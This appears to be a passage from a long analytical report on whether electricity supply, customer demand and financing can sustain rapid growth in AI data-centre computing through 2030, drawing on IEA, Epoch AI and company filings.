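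The developer also applies for a grid connection. Engineers at the utility or grid operator study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load in the busiest hours of the year. If they can't, the utility must first build new lines or substations. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* found that renewable power plants take one to five years to build, as do some of the largest data centres. It also found that transmission work can take three to five times longer. A data centre that takes two years to build could therefore wait six to ten years for a new line.

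New demand on this scale also needs new power plants, and most of those planned for data centres in the United States would burn gas. GE Vernova is one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines. In July 2026, Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

On site, transformers lower the grid voltage to a level that servers can use, and switchgear cuts off a circuit when something fails. The IEA lists transformers among the items in short supply, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA also projects that by 2027 a single advanced server rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Air can't remove that much heat from a rack, so builders run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and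 release the heat outdoors. Electricians have to install all of this equipment. Contractors can hire them away from other projects, but training new ones through an American apprenticeship takes four to five years.

Constructing the building is rarely the longest wait. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The table's figures for permits, transformers and electricians are rough industry norms.

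| What the site needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | months, or indefinite where officials have paused approvals |
| Building and cooling | under two years for the largest sites |
| Transformers and switchgear | two to three years for the largest transformers |
| Electricians | weeks to months to hire, four to five years to train |
| Wind or solar plant | one to five years |
| Large gas turbine, ordered now | about five years |
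| **Grid connection that needs new transmission lines (slowest)** | **six to ten years** |

Developers who finish in two years have avoided the longest waits in this table by ordering equipment before they had a site, finding a place where the grid had spare capacity, or bringing their own generators.

### From chips to gigawatts

Nvidia specifies a maximum of 700 watts for its H100 chip. Its eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to about 1.7 kilowatts per H100, which matches what Meta needed per chip to train Llama 3.1. A million H100s need about 1.7 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* equates one gigawatt with the demand of about a million American homes.

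Newer chips draw more power each but less for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts of IT power (the power available to computing hardware alone) and SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. In June, Epoch AI projected that the two sites would have about 1.0 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents by now, which works out to 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A Blackwell accelerator counts as roughly 2.5 H100s and needs about 2.1 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's peak power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

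| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.7 kW | 1.0–1.2 kW |
| With its share of the server and network | 1.3 kW | 2.1 kW |
| With cooling and electrical losses | 1.7 kW | 2.5–2.9 kW |
| Gigawatts per million chips | 1.7 | 2.5–2.9 |
| Gigawatts per million H100-equivalents | 1.7 | 1.0–1.2 |

AI chips drew an estimated 25 to 43 gigawatts in total by the middle of 2026. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and at the recent growth rate the stock would have reached about 25 million by mid-2026. Each million draws 1.0 to 1.7 gigawatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also puts the total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

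The IEA counts data centres of every kind, including those for ordinary internet services. They have about 120 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, and their electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their consumption doubles to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which takes account of policies that governments have adopted or formally proposed. Capacity also doubles, to 240 gigawatts, and AI accounts for about 90 of the 120 gigawatts added. Consumption of 1,000 terawatt-hours a year averages 114 gigawatts, less than half of that capacity, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and their servers seldom all run at full power.

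Adding 90 gigawatts to AI's current use gives about 115 to 135 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI's trend gives a similar number. Ostrovsky extrapolates the trend to 100 gigawatts for AI in the United States alone, which would be about 140 worldwide if the American share stays at 72 per cent.

Both numbers may be too low for the chips that factories could be making by then. The link between the two is

*growth factor of new computing = growth factor of power added × growth factor of computing per watt*

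The roughly 24 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers will deliver in 2026 need about 25 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI chips have become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Efficiency may now be improving faster. Meta's Hyperion campus should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028, which is about half the power per unit of computing at Abilene. Reaching that level by January 2028 would take efficiency gains of about 70 per cent a year. The next table applies the 40 and 70 per cent rates to the previous section's three cases for chip output.

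| Growth in chip output | Power for AI chips delivered in 2027–2030, if efficiency gains 40% a year | If efficiency gains 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (50% a year) | 120 GW | 75 GW |
| Middle (89%) | 220 GW | 130 GW |
| Fast (125%) | 375 GW | 210 GW |

The IEA's 90 gigawatts would be enough only for the slow case, and only if efficiency improves faster than it has so far. Operators could free some power by scrapping old machines, but all the AI chips sold before 2027 will draw only about 50 gigawatts in total.

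### Why power affects the date more than the cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI servers. Drawing one kilowatt for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers pay.

Servers cost several times as much as the electricity they use. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32,000 per kilowatt. If two thirds of this paid for servers and networks that last five years, they cost about $4,200 per kilowatt each year, six times as much as the electricity. The ratio is probably higher at sites that use Nvidia's chips, which cost more than Amazon's own.

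A company that has its servers ready but must wait a year for a grid connection loses $4,200 of the servers' value per kilowatt, plus the revenue they would have earned. Paying double for electricity over the servers' five-year life would cost only $3,500 more per kilowatt. The company should therefore accept almost any power source that lets it start a year sooner, including an expensive on-site generator. But paying more can't make a utility finish a transmission line next year, and a buyer who pays to move up the queue for turbines delays another buyer.

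### Ways round the queue

**On-site gas.** Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines beside it. Many developers want to do the same or to pay for a gas plant nearby. By August 2026 the IEA had counted planned gas plants linked to data centres totalling about 180 gigawatts in the United States, 11 in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The IEA estimates that only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity could be supplying data centres worldwide.

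The turbine makers' order books explain much of this gap. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). In July it had 116 gigawatts under contract and was selling delivery slots for 2031, which implies that it expects to deliver about 25 gigawatts a year until then. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that only a fifth of its roughly 100 customers operate data centres, though some of its utility customers are also buying turbines to power data centres. Even if every turbine GE Vernova makes from now to 2030 went to an American data centre, the turbines would supply little more than half of the planned 180 gigawatts.

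GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025. This makes little difference to an AI company, because a complete gas plant, if it costs $2,500 per kilowatt, adds about 8 per cent to the cost of a site like New Carlisle. GE Vernova has less reason than an AI company to want turbine production to grow quickly. Its finance chief attributed its rising margins partly to good prices and disciplined order-taking, and if it expands too far, it risks idle factories, as a memory maker does.

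Smaller turbines based on jet engines arrive sooner, but turbine blades are also scarce. Turbines near homes also pollute the air. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines there.

A battery can smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together, which gas generators don't follow well. It can also power a site during the few hours when the grid is short of power. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls on-site storage a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centres. But present batteries run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant through a cloudy, windless week.

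**Cutting load at peak hours.** Utilities size the grid for a few extreme hours, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the existing American grid could serve another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent at peak times, the equivalent of 22 hours of full shutdown a year. The servers would lose about $10 of value per kilowatt in those hours, which is very little compared with the benefit of starting earlier.

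Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be cutting their power use when the grid is strained if it were easy. Operators would have to pause training runs safely and shift customers' requests to other sites at short notice, and grid operators would have to trust them to do so every time. A local line can also be full when the wider grid has power to spare. Texas now requires large new users to accept cut-offs in an emergency. Energy News Beat reports in *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* that Amazon has asked to take half the output of a Texas nuclear plant directly, and that the grid operator and the commission's staff recommended approval on condition of a 30-minute emergency cut-off.

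Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large users are waiting for grid connections. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term.

Companies can also build data centres outside the United States. OpenAI plans to use a campus in the United Arab Emirates with about 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028, and Epoch AI tracks large sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. But other countries also have queues for grid connections. Planned data centres in Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those countries' grids can now supply at their peak. American export rules also limit which countries can receive the best chips.

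A company can train one model at several campuses and send updates between them over fibre-optic cable, as Google DeepMind has already done. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, so a training run that needs 10 gigawatts would almost have to use several sites. A split run isn't limited by the power available in one place, but each site still needs its own grid connection and generators, and the total demand for power stays the same. Answering users' requests is easier to spread across sites than training, because each request runs on a small group of chips.

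### Record sites and missed dates

Delays have not yet stopped the largest sites from growing very fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the highest electrical power capacity at any one site has doubled every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites improved by about 43 per cent a year. This is close to the 40 per cent a year that Epoch AI reports for leading chips.

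In November 2026, the data-centre site with the most power was New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and thinks four out of five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The projects now under construction will fall behind both trends. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would be the largest capacity of any site Epoch AI tracks. That is a doubling in about 16 months from New Carlisle's present size. The largest site's computing power should rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, whereas the seven-month trend would give about 6.5 million. Developers may still start another giant site soon, but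 they would have to build it very quickly to open it by early 2028.

Training runs may soon become too large for any single site. *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, estimates that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. It assumes that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, that chips keep becoming more efficient at the past rate, and that runs get 10 to 20 per cent longer each year. On these assumptions, power per run grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from a little over 100 megawatts in 2025. The paper did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. Fairwater Wisconsin would draw about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling, so the largest run would need as much power as about one and a half such campuses at the low estimate and about six at the high one.

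The late deliveries that led Microsoft to trim its 2026 plan are already holding back its spending. 张 reported that the company expected capex of about $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion. This is limited evidence of a power shortage, because Microsoft did not name the cause of the delays, and late chips or unfinished buildings would have had the same effect. Microsoft also expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, so it treats the capacity as postponed.

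In Texas, the state government has added to the wait for grid connections. By August 2026, large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and paused new grid approvals until it was finished. ERCOT postponed its first joint study of connection requests, which covers 362 projects and 191.8 gigawatts. It must now verify that projects are ready to build before it starts the study, instead of doing both at once as planned (KERA News, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

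In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for these projects. He lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits after that went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause depended on the audit, which ERCOT had still not completed on 3 December, four months after Abbott ordered it. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives a target date of 10 December for the audit and 17 December for the regulators' meeting on the results. Even if the results are favourable, projects may face another pause, because the next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass new rules.

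So far the pause has mainly affected future projects. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings came online around 1 November, though the operator, Oracle, has not confirmed this (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Much of the load in the queue was never going to be built, because developers apply in several places and build in one, much as chip buyers ask for more than they need during a shortage. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that a lot of the load would not come.

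### Whether money can buy power in time

The IEA expects shortages of power equipment, advanced packaging and memory to persist in the coming years, and says its projection of data centres' electricity use would be higher without them. Long lead times support this view for power equipment. A large gas turbine ordered today will arrive after 2030, and most new transmission lines will also be completed after 2030, so most of the large turbines and lines that can help before then are already on order or under construction.

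Ostrovsky thinks American electricity supply will "probably" keep up with demand. American generation has been flat for decades mainly because demand was flat, and companies that can pay for chips can also pay for power. Recent growth supports this view. The IEA tracks 93 sites built specially for AI, and their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of power for AI was too low.

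The two sides disagree less about the total than about how much developers can gain from workarounds (small turbines, batteries and agreements to cut load). The middle case for chip output requires an average of 33 to 55 gigawatts of new AI power a year from 2027 to 2030, compared with about 25 in 2026. Flexible connections could supply much of the difference in the United States if utilities and data centres agree on terms within a year or two. If they don't, the IEA's projection that AI will keep adding power at about the present yearly rate looks more realistic.

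Electricity supply would then slow the growth of computing without stopping it. If the same number of gigawatts were added each year, better chips alone would make the amount of computing power installed grow by 40 to 70 per cent a year. If annual additions of electricity supply grew by 10 per cent a year, that growth would be 54 to 87 per cent, just below the middle case for chip output. Electricity and memory are therefore likely to allow similar growth for the rest of the decade, and which of them is scarcer may change from year to year. Politics is harder to forecast than either, since a company can't overcome a state moratorium by paying more, as it can with an electricity shortage.

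## Demand: whether customers will buy the extra computing

Companies will keep ordering chips at this pace only if customers find uses for the computing and pay for it. Cheaper computing makes more uses worthwhile but brings in less money for each unit sold. Whether total spending rises or falls as prices drop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price.

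### What a lower price does to spending

If the elasticity is a constant *e*, a price change multiplies the quantity bought by (new price ÷ old price)^−*e*. Spending is price times quantity, so

*growth factor of spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1−e)*

If the price halves and *e* is 1.25, spending changes by a factor of 0.5^(−0.25), or 1.19, which is a rise of 19 per cent. If *e* is 0.8, the factor is 0.5^0.2, or 0.87, and spending falls by 13 per cent. At the recent rate of improvement, better chips cut the price by 31 per cent a year.

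| Elasticity | Price falls 31% | Price halves | Price falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −7% | −13% | −37% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +10% | +19% | +78% |
| 2 | +45% | +100% | +900% |

More efficient software has the same effect on the demand for chips. Suppose a new model does a task with half the computing and its price also halves. Customers buy 2^*e* times as many tasks, each needing half as much computing, so total computing used changes by a factor of 2^(*e*−1), again a rise of 19 per cent or a fall of 13 per cent. Economists call the rise the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who saw better steam engines increase the use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI because computing costs are falling sharply while total spending rises, but spending could also be rising for reasons unrelated to price.

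Economists who studied business computers from the mainframe era to the early 1990s mostly estimated price elasticities of demand between 1 and 1.5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 for language models. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, better chips alone would make spending grow by 20 per cent a year, whereas hyperscalers' capex has grown by 70 per cent a year. Falling prices could explain all of that growth only if the elasticity were about 2.4.

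The chip purchases described earlier support the same conclusion. Spending tripled in 2024, when price-performance improved by 23 per cent, which implies an elasticity above 6 if only price mattered. The same calculation for 2025 gives 1.8. Buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More probably, they wanted more computing at any given price because AI models had improved and they expected further improvement. Future spending therefore depends mainly on whether people keep finding new uses, which an elasticity can't predict.

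### What customers have bought so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the best accounts of this demand, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*) and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*). Quarterly figures for 2026, which are unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), show revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, twelve times as much as in the third quarter of 2025.

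Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if sustained. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the drop mostly to stronger competition from OpenAI and others, and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. In November, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about a fifth above the third quarter's annualised revenue. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that growth may slow sharply.

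Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been about $17.6 billion. Average prices therefore fell by about 3 per cent, while usage, valued at the old prices, rose by 52 per cent.

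Existing customers account for most of the increase. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, meaning customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

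Some of this revenue could disappear quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, and that many of the largest customers can cut their spending at will. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include rival AI developers who were training their own models on Claude's answers.

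OpenAI publishes less. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The company's annualised revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. Early in 2026, Epoch AI found that since each company first reached an annual rate of $1 billion, OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Epoch considered it aggressive to extrapolate those trends, but both companies have since grown at least that fast.

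Cloud providers also report strong demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose by 48 per cent, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But these sales overlap with those of the AI companies, because Anthropic rents computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also resell Claude.

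Across the wider economy, AI is spreading much more slowly. The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Despite this expansion, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies that already benefited may be benefiting more, which this measure would not show.

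### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

Revenue doesn't show how much of the available computing power is in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens existing chips could produce and compares the result with signs of demand. The calculation covers all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, sold by the end of 2025. These chips came in racks of 72 and made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. It also requires that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second.

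A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the input together and store intermediate results. Arithmetic speed limits this stage. In the second, called decoding, the chips generate the answer one token at a time. For every token, they must read the stored results and the model's trillion weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, so memory speed limits how fast they can decode.

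Take a GB200 rack that serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes about 869 milliseconds, however many users share the rack, and reading the stored results adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The rack can start the arithmetic for the next batch of requests while its memory is busy with the current one, so the time per batch is the longer of the two:

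*time in milliseconds = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)*

Up to about 870 users, memory is the slower part, and each extra user adds little time because one reading of the weights serves everyone. Above that, arithmetic is slower, and the rack's output stays at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

Real racks produce less. The researchers fitted their model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, collected by SemiAnalysis, and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory speed. They also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This brought the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. For all the racks together, the results were:

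| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 0.5 billion |

Capacity falls fortyfold between the first row and the last. If customers switch from chatting to running agents, they can fill the data centres even if they request no more output tokens than before.

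The study puts supply growth at 3.4-fold a year, the rate for total arithmetic speed. Total memory speed grows 4.1-fold a year. The study measures demand indirectly. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. Both totals include input and output tokens, and both have grown about tenfold a year.

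The researchers also estimated how much demand could come from programmers. About 47 per cent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily, and the researchers assumed that these engineers would use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. Total demand would then be 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second, which is within capacity if requests are short but may be far above it if they are long.

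Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents, and that prices for the largest models would rise while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. The timing depends on how fast demand and capacity grow. If demand starts at a fifth of capacity and grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in 18 months. In November, Epoch AI found that capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, demand would take about 25 months to catch up. So hardware is improving faster for agents than the May study assumed, though still more slowly than token counts are growing.

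Token counts are a weak measure of demand, however, and Epoch AI calls its own measures imperfect. They don't show which model produced the tokens, and a small model may need a hundredth of the computing per token that a large one does. An agent that rereads its notes at every step also adds many input tokens, which take little computing to process when the results are already in memory. Google's total very likely includes the summaries above its search results, which users don't pay for. Prices also fell during the period, so some of the growth is a response to cheaper tokens and would stop if prices stopped falling.

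Spending on computing is a better measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates are well below the growth in tokens but above the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold. The two companies could outgrow the total because they and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If the three companies' computing grew fourfold a year from a quarter of the total, and the total grew 2.6-fold, they would use all of it in a little over three years.

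### What could hold demand back

Slow adoption has not limited spending so far. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census, is growing by about a third a year, while Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold. Revenue has grown faster because a minority of customers use far more than before. Such growth can continue for some time while even the heaviest users keep finding work for the models. Once their spending levels off, growth will depend on firms that have not adopted AI or have not profited from it, and the McKinsey figures give little reason to expect those firms to spend freely.

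People also need time to give AI work and check the results. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens, which an office worker reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 30 working days to read. No one reads most of this text, which is largely an agent's intermediate reasoning and code that automatic tests can check, but someone still has to judge the result. If that takes a fifth of the time a person would have needed to do the work, one person can oversee at most the work of five, however cheap computing becomes.

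AI systems that check each other's work would raise this limit and also use more computing. Some users are clearly far from the limit. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. These researchers know the tools unusually well and don't pay those prices, so the limit may be much lower at other companies.

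Falling token prices could reduce spending on computing even as people use more AI. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The cost of computing has fallen much more slowly, but smaller models keep matching the performance of earlier, larger ones. By the formula above, a ninefold fall in price would cut spending on that level of performance by 36 per cent if the elasticity were 0.8 and raise spending by 73 per cent if the elasticity were 1.25.

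Many customers have responded to falling prices by buying better models instead of spending less. In May, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, yet OpenAI could still sell it. Customers will keep doing this only while better models are worth the extra money. For tasks that a cheap model already does well, such as sorting emails, a better one adds almost nothing, so further price cuts just reduce spending.

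AI companies were rationing computing capacity in spring 2026, which suggests that cheaper tokens were not yet shrinking demand for it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run down faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million weekly developers.

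Usage limits don't prove there is a shortage, however. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions would therefore need limits even if it had plenty of chips. Heim still thinks computing is scarce, and that companies prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access.

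Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence of demand. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure. It said this computing cost "significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts, a premium that a company with idle machines would not pay. Anthropic might have had to pay it because it failed to order enough in advance, but suppliers were still able to charge it.

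### The wage bill as a rough ceiling

Employers will rarely pay more for AI to do a task than they would pay a person. This puts a rough ceiling on what they will spend on replacing labour:

*ceiling = wage bill × share of tasks AI can do × fraction of the saved wages that buyers will pay*

World output was about $118 trillion last year, according to a World Bank figure cited by Mint, and roughly half of that, about $60 trillion, pays for labour. If AI can do a tenth of this work and buyers pay a third of the wages they save, the ceiling on AI revenue is $2 trillion a year. If it can do three tenths and buyers pay half, the ceiling is $9 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $150 billion. If that tripled every year, it would reach $2 trillion in a little over two years and $9 trillion in just under four.

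Demand may reach its limit first in programming, where AI sells best. If the world's 30 million software engineers cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year each, which is only a guess, the total is $1.5 trillion. Spending $300 on AI each working day comes to $75,000 a year per engineer. For the 47 per cent who use AI daily, that would total about $1.1 trillion, or some 70 per cent of the cost of employing the whole profession. Apple may be able to justify that budget for a highly paid engineer, but few other employers could, so demand would reach the top of Epoch AI's range only if prices were much lower.

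Spending on AI could exceed the wage bill, because AI also does work that no one would hire a person for, such as summarising the results of every web search. It could also find drugs or designs worth more than the researchers' pay. But competition can keep spending far below the wage bill. If several companies sell models that can do the same task, the price falls towards the cost of the computing, even if the task used to cost a great deal in wages.

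The ceiling also affects the elasticity. While AI is still replacing people, companies give it new tasks when its price falls, and spending can rise. Once AI does all the tasks it can, a lower price increases the amount companies use only if customers want more of the finished product. A company needs only so many payroll runs a month, for example. Spending on AI could therefore stop growing well before people run out of work to give it, unless each new model can take on tasks the last one couldn't.

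### Telling a shortage from a coming glut

A shortage of computing capacity today could still be followed by a glut in two years, because companies order capacity long before they can use it. Heim notes that a company wants to build exactly as much as it needs but can't forecast how much that is. The signs below would help distinguish a shortage from a glut.

| Sign | Shortage | Coming glut |
|---|---|---|
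| Short-term computing compared with long contracts | costs more | costs less |
| Rent for older chips | holds up or rises | falls by much more than a third a year |
| Chips in buildings that have power | busy | often idle |
| AI companies' price cuts | follow lower costs | reduce profit margins |
| Growth in customers' use | faster than growth in capacity | slower than growth in capacity |

Chips can sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity even when demand is strong, and long order books can overstate demand because a shortage inflates them. Whether demand lasts also depends on where customers get their money. An AI start-up that pays for computing with its investors' funds may stop buying when they stop investing, whereas a bank that saves money with AI has reason to keep buying.

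In late 2026, most signs still point to a shortage. Short-term computing is expensive, and Microsoft has more demand than it can serve. Anthropic's operating margin is a less clear sign. It fell from 19 to 15 per cent in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and the cost of the company's donation programme. Nolan attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term computing, which fits a shortage, but thinks competitors' price cuts may also be putting pressure on Anthropic's prices. If short-term computing gets cheaper and margins keep falling, a glut will be the more likely explanation.

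A modest slowdown in demand would be enough to leave much of the computing capacity idle. If data centres are full today and operators have ordered enough chips for capacity to grow 2.6-fold a year, but usage only doubles each year, 23 per cent of capacity would be idle after one year and 41 per cent after two.

Operators can bring idle machines into use by cutting prices. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.25, they would have to cut prices by about 19 per cent to sell the first year's surplus, and their revenue would be 5 per cent higher than if they had left the machines idle. If the elasticity were 0.8, they would have to cut prices by 28 per cent, and their revenue would be 6 per cent lower. Customers need time to find new uses, so the elasticity is probably lower in the first months than over several years, and prices could fall by more than 28 per cent before demand caught up.

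## Finance: who pays, and what revenue would repay it

A data centre's owner pays for the chips and the building before customers use them, then recovers the money over several years. Until 2026 the hyperscalers could fund this spending with cash from their existing businesses. They now also need money from lenders and new shareholders, who can refuse to provide it.

### From operating cash to new shares

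Operating cash flow, which comes from advertising, shopping and cloud services, is the cheapest source of money because a company needs no outsider's consent to spend it, but it no longer covers capex. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, examined six companies: the four hyperscalers, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026), they together had $644 billion of cash flow left after dividends in the year to June 2026, and their capex for 2026 will be about $800 billion.

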